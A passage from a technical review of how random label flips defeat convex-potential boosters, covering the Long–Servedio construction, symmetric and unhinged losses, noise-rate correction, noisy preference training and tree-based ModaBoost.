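| (0.01, −0.01) | 2 | −0.165 | 0.459 | 0.441 |
| (0.01, 0.05) | 1 | 0.962 | 0.724 | 0.176 |

Each contribution is the pull multiplied by the relevant coordinate and the number of copies. Along α₂, the puller contributes 0.05 × 0.176 = 0.0088 and the penalizers contribute −2 × 0.01 × 0.441 = −0.0088. Along α₁, the penalizers and the puller contribute 0.0088 + 0.0018 = 0.0106, which cancels the −0.0106 from the large margin example. Because the average loss is convex, a point where the contributions cancel along both coordinates is a global minimum.

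Both penalizers have negative scores, so the clean error is 1/2. By the error identity, the noisy error is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The weights (1, 0), or any positive multiple of them, have a noisy error of 0.1, so empirical risk minimisation would not select the booster's answer, given enough data. But the booster minimises average loss, and its answer has an average loss of 0.568, while no classifier that gets all four examples right can go below 0.588. As an earlier section showed, RCN preserves the ranking of classifiers by error, but it can make the ranking by loss disagree with that ranking.

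The direction (1, 0) does worse because the three small examples would reach their ideal score of 2.2 only if α₁ were about 220, which would give each flipped copy of the large margin example a loss of about 220. Multiplied by the flipped copies' probability of 0.1, that is a loss of 22.

AdaBoost makes the same two mistakes on this data. Its potential e^(−z) has its minimum near (1.13, 10.4), which gives the penalizers a score of about −0.09.

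### The same examples with clean labels

Without flips, increasing α₁ always raises all four scores and lowers all four losses, because every example has a positive first coordinate. With weights (1000, 0), for instance, the scores are 1000, 10, 10 and 10, and the average loss is about 0.00003.

An average loss below 0.173 on clean data also guarantees that the classifier labels all four examples correctly. Each misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so even one mistake would make the average at least (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.173.

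When a classifier fits the clean data perfectly, the average loss has no minimum, because doubling the classifier's weights always reduces it. Once labels are randomly flipped, every input appears with both labels, so very large weights give a high average loss whatever their direction. In their 2021 note, Long and Servedio proved that a minimiser then exists for every convex potential function, provided the inputs have finite variance. On these examples, the minimiser for the noisy data is a bad classifier.

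### Why some margin works for every potential

For a general φ, the slope of the average noisy loss at a score s is

(1 − η)φ′(s) − ηφ′(−s).

At s = 0 the slope equals (1 − 2η)φ′(0), which is negative. The slope never decreases as s grows, because φ is convex. It eventually becomes positive, because φ′(s) tends to zero while −φ′(−s) is at least −φ′(0). The proof relies on these properties and the slope's continuity, so it holds whether the potential is exponential or almost linear for negative scores.

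Long and Servedio look for a minimiser in the direction (1, 1 + γ), just past the line where the penalizers become misclassified. For each γ, they choose the length of the weight vector so that the slope along α₂ is zero. The slope along α₁ is then positive when γ is very small and negative when γ is large. By continuity, it is zero for some γ in between, and at that γ the chosen vector is a global minimiser. They also show that this γ is below 1/6, so every example lies within distance 1 of the origin.

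For the LogitBoost potential at η = 0.1, this method gives γ ≈ 0.055 and a minimiser near (3.01, 3.18), which only just misclassifies the penalizers, with a score of about −0.009. The worked case uses a smaller margin, which makes the mistake easier to see. At a larger margin of γ = 0.1, the minimiser is near (4.0, 1.6) and classifies all four examples correctly.

### Early stopping

Practitioners often limit the number of boosting rounds to avoid fitting the noise too closely. This would help in the worked case, where the first round changes only α₁ and produces weights of about (2.34, 0), which classify everything correctly. The second round raises α₂ to almost 19 and ruins the classifier's accuracy.

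Long and Servedio constructed a case where early stopping doesn't help by rotating all the examples about the origin. This rotates the minimiser by the same angle and leaves the data separable, so a suitable rotation puts the minimiser on one of the axes. If the first round picks that axis, it reaches the minimiser immediately, and later rounds can't reduce the loss further. Stopping after any number of rounds then gives the same classifier, which gets half the examples wrong.

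This requires the initial slope to be steepest along the correct axis, which depends on the direction (1, 1 + γ). With γ ≈ 0.055, a rotation of about 43 degrees puts the minimiser on the second axis, and the initial slope along that axis is about 26% steeper than along the other. The rotation would not work at γ = 0.01, because the minimiser then points almost at right angles to the steepest initial direction. Early stopping therefore fails on specially chosen data, but it can still prevent failure on other data where the booster would eventually go wrong.

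### A bound on the weights

Another common remedy is to limit the L1 norm of the weights by requiring |α₁| + |α₂| ≤ C for a fixed C, which limits how confident the vote can be. Long and Servedio prove that for every potential, every noise rate, every C and every β > 0, there is a separable data set on which the restricted booster misclassifies at least a fraction 1/2 − β of the clean examples.

A different data set shows the failure when the total weight |α₁| + |α₂| is at most C. One positive example is at (2γ, −γ), and another, slightly less probable, is at (−γ, 2γ). Equal positive weights classify both correctly. But if γ is tiny compared with 1/C, all the scores allowed by the bound are close to zero, where the potential is almost a straight line. The booster then gains about as much from raising a score that is already positive as from correcting a negative one. Increasing α₁ raises the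 average score slightly more than increasing α₂ by the same amount, so the booster puts all the weight on α₁ and misclassifies the example at (−γ, 2γ).

This part of the theorem is less informative about noise than the other parts. The calculation gives the same answer with η = 0, so a booster with that bound would fail on the clean data too, because the bound is too tight for the margin.

The bound C is also fixed before training, without using the data. On the four examples of the worked case, a bound of C = 2 gives the weights (2, 0), which are perfect, while a bound above 21.1 has no effect, so the booster reaches its bad minimum. A method that chose C from the data might therefore succeed where every fixed choice fails. Long and Servedio suspect that this would not work in general, but they leave the question open.

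### Why boosting can still be consistent

The year before the theorem appeared, Bartlett and Traskin proved that AdaBoost is consistent if it stops after n^(1−a) rounds on n examples, for some a between 0 and 1. Its error then approaches the lowest possible error as n grows. This result covers noisy labels, so it seems to conflict with the theorem.

The two results make different assumptions about the base classifiers. Bartlett and Traskin assume denseness, which means that weighted votes of the base classifiers can get arbitrarily close to the lowest average loss any function can achieve. In the worked case, the best unrestricted function gives every example a score of ln 9, for an average loss of 0.325. A weighted vote of the two coordinates cannot go below 0.568, so denseness fails.

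With unrestricted scores, the booster could give every input the same moderate score. A linear score that points in a safe direction cannot do this, because it has to be far larger on (1, 0) than on the penalizers. Long and Servedio describe the result as a forced choice between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss.

Many richer sets of base classifiers satisfy denseness for every distribution. Bartlett and Traskin's examples include all halfspaces, all rectangles and decision trees with d + 1 leaves on d features. The theorem therefore applies most directly to boosting over a fixed, limited list of features. It does not establish how modern tree-based systems such as LightGBM and CatBoost behave under random classification noise, although *ITBoost* (2026) describes them as fundamentally susceptible to label noise. Consistency is a guarantee only in the limit of unlimited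 data, so a consistent system can still perform poorly on a realistic sample.

### The experiment with 21 features

In the theorem, the base classifiers return graded values, whereas many real boosters combine plain yes-or-no answers. Long and Servedio did not extend the proof to that case. They tested it with 100 artificial data sets of 4,000 examples each. Every example has a random label y and 21 features with values ±1, and each feature serves as a base classifier. The three kinds of example correspond to those in the proof:

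- 1,000 large margin examples, in which all 21 features equal y;
- 1,000 pullers, in which the first 11 features equal y and the last 10 equal −y;
- 2,000 penalizers, in which a random five of the first 11 features and a random six of the last 10 equal y, and the other ten equal −y.

At least 11 of the 21 features agree with y in every example, so a majority vote is always right, with a normalised margin of at least 1/21. But a booster that relies mainly on the first 11 features tends to misclassify the penalizers, where only five of those 11 are correct, though it does well on the large margin examples and the pullers.

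Long and Servedio flipped each label in their data sets with probability 0.1 and ran three boosters for 100 rounds each. The average training errors were 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. These errors are measured against the noisy labels, so even a majority vote would have about 10% error. The error identity gives clean errors of roughly 29%, 25% and 21%, which are approximate on training data because the boosters have adapted to the particular labels that flipped.

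Freund repeated the test on smaller data sets of 800 examples, with 300 rounds of boosting. AdaBoost disagreed with 28.1% of the flipped labels and 24.3% of the clean ones, and LogitBoost with 26.6% and 22.6%. Freund found that LogitBoost separated the large margin examples and pullers well but scattered the penalizers almost at random around zero. Penalizers make up half the data, so getting about half of them wrong accounts for a clean error of about 25%.

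Freund points out that this is underfitting. These boosters fit the training labels much worse than a majority vote does, so more data would not solve the problem. An overfitting booster would instead match the flipped training labels too well and fail on new data.

How badly these boosters fail depends on the margin. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) found this in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* by comparing two versions of the design. They trained on 1,600 examples for 200 rounds and averaged the results of ten runs. In one version, at least 11 features agree with the label, as before. In the other, at least 13 do, which raises the margin from 1/21 to 5/21. The table gives errors on new examples with clean labels.

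| Noise rate | AdaBoost, margin 1/21 | LogitBoost, margin 1/21 | AdaBoost, margin 5/21 | LogitBoost, margin 5/21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 23% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 23% | 23% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 24% | 12% | 11% |

At the narrow margin, 10% noise does almost as much damage as 30%, but it does hardly any at the wider margin. With the wider margin, the penalizers match the label on six of the first 11 features, so a vote that relies on those 11 features can still classify them correctly.

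### Noise rates that depend on the margin

The theorem shows that for any fixed nonzero noise rate, a convex booster fails at some margin γ. It doesn't settle whether a convex booster can tolerate noise that is low compared with γ, but the four examples suggest that it can.

Suppose the LogitBoost minimiser got the penalizers wrong. Each would then have a score of zero or less and a pull of at least 1/2 − η. Balance along α₂ makes the puller's pull two fifths of a penalizer's, so along α₁ the three small examples together contribute at least 2.4γ(1/2 − η). The large margin example has to cancel this, but its downward pull is always less than η. The mistake is therefore possible only if

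η > 1.2γ(1 − 2η).

At γ = 0.01 the threshold is about 1.2%. Noise of 10% is far above it, but at 1% noise the same booster would classify all four examples correctly.

*Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) gives a general result of this kind for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − z), which support vector machines use. The hinge loss is convex but has a kink at 1, so it isn't a convex potential function in Long and Servedio's sense. The paper measures the margin M with Euclidean lengths and restricts the weights accordingly. If some halfspace classifies all but a fraction ν of the examples correctly with margin M, the halfspace that minimises the hinge loss has an error below (1 + 1/M)ν.

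Under RCN on separable data, ν is simply η. Combining their bound with the error identity gives

clean error < η / (M(1 − 2η)).

The clean error is at most about 1% when M = 0.1 and η = 0.001, but when M = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 and so provides no guarantee.

Ben-David and colleagues also prove that no convex loss can improve on the hinge guarantee by more than a factor of two, and that the worst case for the exponential loss grows exponentially in 1/M. These bounds let the wrong labels fall in the worst possible places, so they do not show that uniform flips do as much harm. *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise* (Long and Servedio, 2011) shows that a method minimising a convex loss can reach error ε only if the noise rate is at most of order εγ. That result does not establish the same limit for uniform flips, because it assumes an adversary who may replace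 inputs as well as labels. Some boosters, including those in Servedio's *Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise*, which limit the weight of any one example, achieve noise rates that depend on γ even against such an adversary.

Hinge loss minimisation can tolerate much more noise when the inputs are well-behaved. Talwar (2020) considers inputs with d features and length at most 1 in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*. The inputs are spread fairly evenly in all directions within each class, and the margin is at least a constant times 1/√d. Minimising the hinge loss then gives a clean error close to zero as long as the fraction of flipped labels stays below some constant, even if an adversary chooses which labels to flip.

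Talwar's proof depends on how strongly the mislabelled examples can pull the classifier in any one direction. In d dimensions, these examples point in many different directions, so their combined pull along any one of them is only about 1/√d of what it would be if they were aligned. In Long and Servedio's construction, the harmful label flips all fall on copies of the point (1, 0), so their pulls add up in full.

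## Can a different loss function make training robust to label flips?

### The symmetry condition

Convex boosters fail under RCN because label flips can change which classifier has the lowest average loss, even though they never change which one makes the fewest mistakes. A loss that behaved like the error rate in this respect would avoid the problem. Let z be an example's label times the classifier's score, so that flipping the label turns z into −z. A loss φ is symmetric if, for some constant K and every z,

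φ(z) + φ(−z) = K.

The 0-1 loss is the simplest case. It is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so a prediction's losses under the two possible labels always add up to K = 1.

To see why symmetry is enough, take any classifier and average its loss over D̄_η. With probability 1 − η an example keeps its label and its loss φ(z). With probability η its loss becomes φ(−z), which equals K − φ(z). Therefore

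noisy loss = (1 − η) × clean loss + η(K − clean loss) = (1 − 2η) × clean loss + ηK.

For the mistake count, this is the error identity again. Since 1 − 2η is positive, the noisy loss is an increasing linear function of the clean loss, so the same classifier minimises both within any class. A symmetric loss is therefore RCN-robust, meaning its minimiser over a given class has the same clean error whether the loss is minimised on D or on D̄_η. As with ERM, the learner doesn't need to know η but needs more data as η grows.

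*Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) defined robustness this way and proved it for the mistake count. *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry, 2014) extended the proof to every symmetric loss. Van Rooyen and colleagues then proved a converse, that a loss must be symmetric if its clean and noisy averages rank all scoring rules, including randomised ones, in the same order for every distribution and noise rate.

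A loss can be robust over a particular class of classifiers without being symmetric. The square loss (1 − z)² isn't symmetric, but Manwani and Sastry showed that RCN only multiplies the weights of its best linear classifier by 1 − 2η, which doesn't change the sign of the classifier's output. On the Iris flower data, flipping 30% of the labels lowered the accuracy of least squares from 92.7% to 90.1% and that of a support vector machine from 98.7% to 83.7%.

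### Why almost no convex loss is symmetric

Manwani and Sastry use three inputs to show how the usual convex losses fail. The inputs 5 and 10 are labelled −1, 11 is labelled +1, and the classifier answers +1 above a threshold. Minimising the exponential loss on clean labels puts the threshold at 10.5, which is correct. At η = 0.3 the threshold drops to 8.3 and the classifier gets 10 wrong. With the threshold at 10.5, a copy of the input 5 with a flipped label has a loss of e^5.5, or about 245, so minimising the loss moves the threshold towards 5. The logistic loss puts the threshold at 9.9, so the classifier still gets 10 wrong.

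Any loss φ(z) splits, like a statistical query, into an odd part and an even part. RCN multiplies the average of the odd part, (φ(z) − φ(−z))/2, by 1 − 2η. The even part, (φ(z) + φ(−z))/2, does not depend on the label, so its average stays the same. For the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−z)), the odd part is −z/2, which rewards scores that agree with the label, and the even part penalizes large scores of either sign. At η = 0.4, the flips cut the reward to a fifth but leave the penalty unchanged, so a classifier can lower its average loss by giving up some correct answers to avoid large scores. A symmetric loss has a constant even part, so this imbalance cannot arise.

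A symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. Symmetry means that φ(z) = K − φ(−z), and if φ is convex, the right side is concave, so φ must be both. Ghosh and colleagues therefore turned to non-convex losses such as the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), and the ramp loss, which slopes down in a straight line between two flat stretches. Both are smoothed-out versions of the mistake count, and both can have local minima where gradient descent gets stuck.

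A non-convex loss is not necessarily robust to label flips. van Rooyen and colleagues searched a fine grid of weights for the minimisers of two non-convex, non-symmetric losses on the four examples from the previous section, with γ = 1/60 and 30% noise. Both minimisers misclassified half the clean examples.

### The unhinged loss

The remaining option is a linear loss. In 2015, van Rooyen and colleagues proposed the loss φ(z) = 1 − z and called it "unhinged" because it is the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) without the flat part. It is symmetric with K = 2, and up to scaling and shifting it is the only convex loss with the stronger form of robustness.

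The theorem on convex potentials doesn't apply to the unhinged loss, because a convex potential tends to zero for large z, whereas the unhinged loss keeps falling. Suppose a classifier gives an input a score of 5 in favour of its true label and η = 0.1. The flipped copies have a loss of 6 and the others −4, so the average is −3. Under AdaBoost's exponential loss, the flipped copies alone would add 0.1 × e⁵, or about 15, to the average. With the unhinged loss, correct labels lower the average more than flipped ones raise it at any score in favour of the true label, as long as η is below 1/2.

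A loss that falls forever has no minimum over all linear classifiers. If μ is the average of yx over D, the average loss of the weights w is

1 − w·μ,

and doubling any w with w·μ > 0 lowers it further. The learner therefore limits the length of w to some r. Among vectors of that length, w·μ is largest when w points in the same direction as μ, so the minimiser is μ rescaled to length r. The choice of r changes the size of the scores but not their signs, so it needs no tuning. Under RCN the average of yx becomes (1 − 2η)μ, which is shorter but has the same direction.

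Training thus reduces to computing an average. The vector μ is the mean positive input minus the mean negative input, each multiplied by its class's share of the examples. If the classes are equally common and their means are equally far from the origin, the classifier assigns each input to the class with the nearer mean. Statisticians had long used this rule, called the nearest centroid classifier, and the new result was that it is robust to label flips. With a kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, the classifier compares an input's total similarity to the positive training examples with its total similarity to the negative ones.

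A support vector machine with a strong enough penalty learns the same rule, so it is also robust. It minimises the hinge loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weights. If no input is longer than R and λ is at least R², the penalty keeps every score between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss equals 1 − z, so the solution is exactly the unhinged one. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove that, as λ grows, the solution for any twice-differentiable convex potential approaches the same direction.

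### How the unhinged loss performed

On the four examples on which convex potentials fail, μ is ((1 + 3γ)/4, 3γ/4), which gives each penalizer a positive score of γ/4. The unhinged classifier therefore gets all four right for every margin γ and every noise rate. van Rooyen and colleagues confirmed this on samples of 800 examples and also tested natural data. They used almost no regularization with the hinge loss and, on the natural data, tuned a threshold on the noisy training labels. The table gives the average error on clean test labels, in percent, over 125 trials.

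| Data | Loss | η = 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long–Servedio examples | hinge | 0 | 15 | 21 | 38 | 42 |
| | unhinged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Handwritten digits, 0 or 7 | hinge | 0 | 10 | 19 | 31 | 39 |
| | unhinged | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| DNA splice sites | hinge | 5 | 15 | 21 | 25 | 31 |
| | unhinged | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 22 |

The loss performs best on the digits. On the splice data, its error barely changes as the noise rate rises, but it starts at 19%. The logistic loss has a lower error at every noise rate up to 0.3, where it reaches 14%.

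An error rate that stays constant as η increases can also be misleading. On a housing data set, the unhinged loss kept an error of 5% up to η = 0.3, the best of all the losses tested. But only about 7% of those examples are positive, so always answering "negative" does nearly as well. With the unhinged loss, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one only 31% of the time, which is worse than chance.

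### A robust loss can still produce a bad classifier

RCN-robustness guarantees that noise does no harm. It doesn't guarantee that the classifier was any good to begin with, and a loss that is always zero also meets the definition. Long and Servedio replied in 2021 with a data set on which the unhinged loss fails without any noise. It has three distinct inputs, all with the label +1:

- (1, 0), with probability 1/4;
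- (γ, √(1 − γ²)), with probability 1/4;
- (γ, −2γ), with probability 1/2.

The weights (1, 0) classify everything correctly with margin γ. At γ = 0.05, the second input is (0.05, 0.9987) and the third is (0.05, −0.1). The unhinged minimiser points along μ, which is (0.25 + 0.0125 + 0.025, 0.2497 − 0.05) = (0.2875, 0.1997).

| Input | Probability | Score with (1, 0) | Score with (0.2875, 0.1997) |
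|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1/4 | 1 | 0.288 |
| (0.05, 0.9987) | 1/4 | 0.05 | 0.214 |
| (0.05, −0.1) | 1/2 | 0.05 | −0.006 |

The third input gets a negative score, so the clean error is 1/2. This is true for every γ below 0.0901. Flipping labels at rate 0.2 would shorten μ to (0.1725, 0.1198) and leave the error at 1/2, as robustness implies.

The third input is twice as common as either of the others, but it lies so close to the origin that it hardly affects the average. Because the loss is a straight line, correcting a negative score also lowers it no more than raising a positive score by the same amount, as with the tightly bounded boosters in the previous section. Among weights of length 1, the bad direction has an average loss of 0.650, lower than the 0.713 of the perfect direction (1, 0). The loss is useless for boosting because its slope never changes, so coordinate descent from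 zero keeps picking the same base classifier, whereas AdaBoost puts more weight on the examples it got wrong.

van Rooyen and colleagues had already published a smaller failure of this kind, along with a remedy that limits every score to between −1 and 1 instead of limiting the length of the weights. That remedy works on their example but not on this one, where it gives weights of about (1, 0.95) and a score of −0.045 for the third input. They had also proved that, among all functions with scores between −B and B, the unhinged minimiser gives each input a score of B or −B according to its more likely label. Linear functions cannot do this on the three inputs above, because the first is far longer than the third.

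The square loss has the same weakness. On the four examples from the previous section, its minimizer misclassifies both penalizers if γ is below 1/12, even with clean labels.

The sigmoid loss avoids this failure if the weight vector is allowed to have a large norm. On the three inputs, any classifier that gets the third one wrong has an average sigmoid loss of at least 1/4, while the weights (200, 0) have an average loss below 0.0001. Because the loss is symmetric, label flips don't change its minimiser. But the loss isn't convex, which can make the minimiser harder to find.

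### Natural data and neural networks

Natural data are usually easier to classify than these constructions. Long and Servedio acknowledge that other researchers had obtained reasonable accuracy with the unhinged loss, and note that it closely resembles Naive Bayes classification with a round Gaussian cloud for each class. If the classes are round clouds of equal width, comparing distances to their centres is the right way to classify a point.

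Part of that evidence concerns a different loss. One of the two studies they cite, by Giorgio Patrini and colleagues, trained neural networks with a loss equal to minus the score of the labelled class. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* points out that this is not symmetric when there are several classes. The symmetric version also adds the average score of all C classes:

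−z_y + (z₁ + … + z_C)/C.

The paper reports tests of this version on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images the networks classified correctly.

| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 40% flipped | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (standard) | 93.5 | 69.7 | 77.3 | 47.8 |
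| Unhinged | 93.0 | 86.2 | 74.7 | 59.9 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8 | 84.3 | 16.7 | 7.3 |
| α-MAE | 92.6 | 88.2 | 74.0 | 65.9 |

The unhinged loss reduces performance only a little on clean labels here and improves it a great deal on noisy ones. A neural network learns its own features, so it can probably rearrange the inputs until comparing class averages works, which a linear classifier on fixed features cannot do. However, the settings for every loss were chosen at 80% noise and kept at all other rates, which may not be ideal for cross-entropy.

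Mean absolute error (MAE) is one minus the probability that the network gives to the labelled class. With two classes it is the sigmoid loss. MAE is symmetric, but a network trained with it hardly learns on CIFAR-100, even with clean labels. An untrained network gives each of the 100 classes a probability of about 0.01, where the slope of MAE in the labelled class's score is only about a hundredth of the slope of cross-entropy. The proof of robustness is about the minimiser and doesn't show that training will reach it. The α-MAE loss, new in this paper, adds some of the unhinged loss to MAE. A weighted sum of symmetric losses is still symmetric, and the unhinged part keeps the slope from vanishing.

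Other recent work relaxes the symmetry condition. *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning* (2025) calls symmetry "overly strict" and bounds the damage from noise for losses that are only approximately symmetric. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) draws on asymmetric losses, a wider family that includes the symmetric ones and tolerates noise as long as clean labels dominate.

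### Correcting the loss for a known noise rate

If the learner knows η, it can keep an ordinary loss and undo the effect of the flips. Let ℓ(t, y) be the loss of a score t when the label is y. When both classes have the same flip rate, Natarajan and colleagues replace it with

ℓ̃(t, y) = ((1 − η)ℓ(t, y) − ηℓ(t, −y)) / (1 − 2η).

To check that this works, fix a score t and a true label y. The learner sees y with probability 1 − η and −y with probability η, so the average corrected loss is

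(1 − η)ℓ̃(t, y) + ηℓ̃(t, −y) = ((1 − η)² − η²)ℓ(t, y) / (1 − 2η).

The two ℓ(t, −y) terms cancel because both have size η(1 − η)ℓ(t, −y) and their signs are opposite. Since (1 − η)² − η² = 1 − 2η, the remaining terms simplify to ℓ(t, y). Averaging over all examples shows that, for every classifier, the corrected loss on D̄_η equals the original loss on D. The correction divides the odd part of the loss by 1 − 2η, just as a statistical query learner divides its label-dependent averages.

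For the logistic loss, the identity ln(1 + e^z) = ln(1 + e^(−z)) + z reduces the formula to

ln(1 + e^(−z)) − ηz/(1 − 2η).

The corrected logistic loss is the ordinary logistic loss plus a straight line, so it is still convex. At η = 0.2 the extra term is −z/3, and as η approaches 1/2 the straight line dominates and the loss increasingly resembles the unhinged loss. Natarajan and colleagues show that the correction preserves convexity whenever the loss has the same second derivative for both labels, as the logistic and square losses do. The hinge loss does not meet this condition, and its corrected version is not convex. At η = 0.2 the corrected hinge loss has slopes of −4/3, −5/3 and −1/3 from left to right, and a convex function's slope can never decrease.

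The correction increases the variance of the loss. Take a score of 5 in favour of the true label, where the logistic loss is 0.007. At η = 0.4, the corrected loss is about −10 if the label survived and about +15 if it flipped. Its expected value is still 0.007, but a sample average gets close to that only with a great many examples. The paper's bound on the gap between sample averages and true averages grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η), so the number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2η)². On a heart-disease data set with 270 patients, the corrected logistic loss reached 83% accuracy at 20% noise but only 57% at 40% noise, compared with 56% for always choosing the larger class.

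The assumed noise rate must also be about right. If it is too low, some of the imbalance between reward and penalty remains, and if it is too high, the corrected logistic loss can fall without limit as scores grow. Even the true rate can cause this in a finite sample. If η = 0.1 but only 9% of the labels on some input flipped, raising the score on that input always lowers the average loss. Limiting the weights prevents the loss from falling indefinitely. Natarajan and colleagues chose the rates by cross-validation on noisy data, and report that moderate errors in them did little harm.

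### Flexible models and preference data

A sufficiently flexible model may need neither a correction nor a symmetric loss, just as boosting can be consistent when the base classifiers are rich enough. van Rooyen and colleagues prove that if the learner can choose any function, every loss whose unrestricted minimiser picks the more likely label is RCN-robust. An experiment by Natarajan and colleagues broadly agrees with this. On a benchmark with two banana-shaped classes, an ordinary support vector machine with a flexible kernel had 90.8% accuracy with clean labels and 88.5% when 40% of them were flipped.

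Language models are very flexible, and developers train them on human preferences, which are binary labels marking the better of two responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, applies the logistic loss to the difference between the two responses' scores. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that swapping the responses reverses the label. So if annotators err at different rates depending on whether the first or second response is better, randomly swapping the order within pairs turns their errors into RCN at the average of the two rates.

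The experiments flipped preferences in two public data sets and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 20,000 pairs from each. Another AI model judged how often the trained model's answers were more helpful than reference answers.

| Loss | Anthropic HH, clean | Anthropic HH, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, clean | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
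| Corrected logistic, true η | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

The correction made no difference, even with the exact noise rate. It makes the loss correct on average but doesn't reduce the sampling error, and in a model this flexible, bias in the loss may not have been the problem. The sigmoid loss did better, but it was already ahead on clean labels, so robustness explains only part of its lead at 40% noise.

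Nishimori and colleagues left the unhinged loss out of this test after a trial on picking the larger of two handwritten digits. With no added flips, training with the unhinged loss gave 77.7% accuracy, compared with 89.8% for the logistic loss and 91.2% for the sigmoid loss. At 40% noise, its accuracy was 61.6%, above the logistic loss's 58.3% but below the sigmoid loss's 68.8%.

Minimising the logistic loss recovers the probability of each label, which minimising a symmetric loss cannot do. For example, if scores are limited to between −B and B, minimising the unhinged loss gives an input the score B whether its label is positive 51% or 99% of the time. That is enough for a learner that only needs to pick the better of two responses, but one that needs to know how much better it is must use another loss.

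## Can a different classifier or boosting method succeed where convex boosters fail?

### A puzzle about label probabilities

One approach replaces the convex potential with a symmetric loss but keeps the linear classifier. In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) instead kept the convex loss and the boosting procedure and changed the kind of classifier. They concluded that the restriction to linear classifiers causes the failure Long and Servedio found.

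Their argument starts from a puzzle about proper losses, which are losses whose average is lowest when the learner reports the true probability. For example, suppose a learner reports a probability q that a label is +1, and its loss is −ln q if the label is +1 and −ln(1 − q) if it is −1. If the label is +1 90% of the time, the average loss is 0.325 for reporting 0.9 and 0.551 for reporting 0.6. LogitBoost minimises this loss, converting the score s to the probability σ(s). *What killed the Convex Booster?*, the 2022 version of the same work, proves that every well-behaved proper loss that treats the two labels alike becomes a convex potential function, up to a constant, when written in terms of the score.

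In the four-example data set on which convex boosters fail, every input has the label +1 with probability 0.9 when η = 0.1. A learner that reported 0.9 for every input would classify all four examples correctly. However, minimising a loss whose expected value is lowest when the learner reports 0.9 can produce a classifier that gets two of the four wrong.

This is because properness concerns one input at a time. Reporting 0.9 everywhere requires the same moderate score on every input, which a linear vote over the two coordinates cannot give, as an earlier section explained.

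Mansour and his co-authors also examined losses that penalise false positives and false negatives differently, which Long and Servedio's theorem does not cover. Minimising these losses also fails on similar data, and with enough noise, some of the resulting classifiers misclassify more than half of the clean examples.

### How ModaBoost works

To isolate the effect of the classifier, the paper introduces ModaBoost, a booster that can build several kinds of classifier with the same loss and the same procedure. It starts with a score of zero for every input. In each round it:

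1. picks a region of the input space;
2. gives each example in the region a weight equal to the gap between its label, written as 0 or 1, and its current probability estimate;
3. passes these weighted examples to a weak learner, an algorithm that returns a base classifier slightly better than guessing;
4. adds a multiple α of that base classifier to the score, inside the region only, choosing α so that the base classifier has no correlation with the label under the new weights.

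For instance, a positive example with an estimate of 0.7 has a weight of 0.3. Step 4 minimises the average loss along the chosen base classifier, as a convex potential booster does.

The regions determine what kind of classifier ModaBoost builds. If every region is the whole input space, it builds a linear vote and fails as the theorem predicts. With the square loss, its accuracy can then fall to 50% within two rounds. If each region is one leaf of a decision tree, it builds a decision tree. It can also build a nearest-neighbour classifier, where each region contains the inputs that have a particular training example among their nearest neighbours.

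### Why a tree's leaves keep the right sign

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions and gives one answer for all the inputs that reach the same leaf. ModaBoost sets the probability estimate in a leaf equal to the share of positive labels there. As with the label probability of a single input, flips turn a clean share p into a noisy share of

η + (1 − 2η)p,

which is above 1/2 exactly when p is. For a leaf with 70% positive labels, noise at η = 0.2 lowers the share to 62% and the LogitBoost score from 0.85 to 0.49. The leaf's answer is less confident but still positive.

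This calculation uses no other information about the examples. Flipped labels in one leaf of a tree do not affect the estimate in another, whereas in a linear classifier, flipped copies of (1, 0) reduce the weight α₁, which also determines the scores of the other inputs.

This argument takes the tree's questions as given, but flips could also change which questions the learner chooses. With the square loss, they do not change the ranking of possible splits. The minimum loss in a leaf is then p(1 − p), and the flips turn it into

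η(1 − η) + (1 − 2η)²p(1 − p).

If the probabilities are exact, the split with the lowest average loss on clean labels therefore also has the lowest average loss on noisy labels. The logistic loss has no such identity, so noise can change which split is chosen.

Losses that treat the labels differently need an extra condition, because their threshold is not 1/2. Suppose a leaf predicts positive when its share of positive labels exceeds 0.3, and η = 0.2. A leaf with a clean share (the share before noise) of 0.2 should predict negative, but noise raises the share to 0.32, so it predicts positive. To avoid this error, the learner must keep splitting until every leaf has a clean share below 1/6 or above 1/2.

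### The toy experiments and their limits

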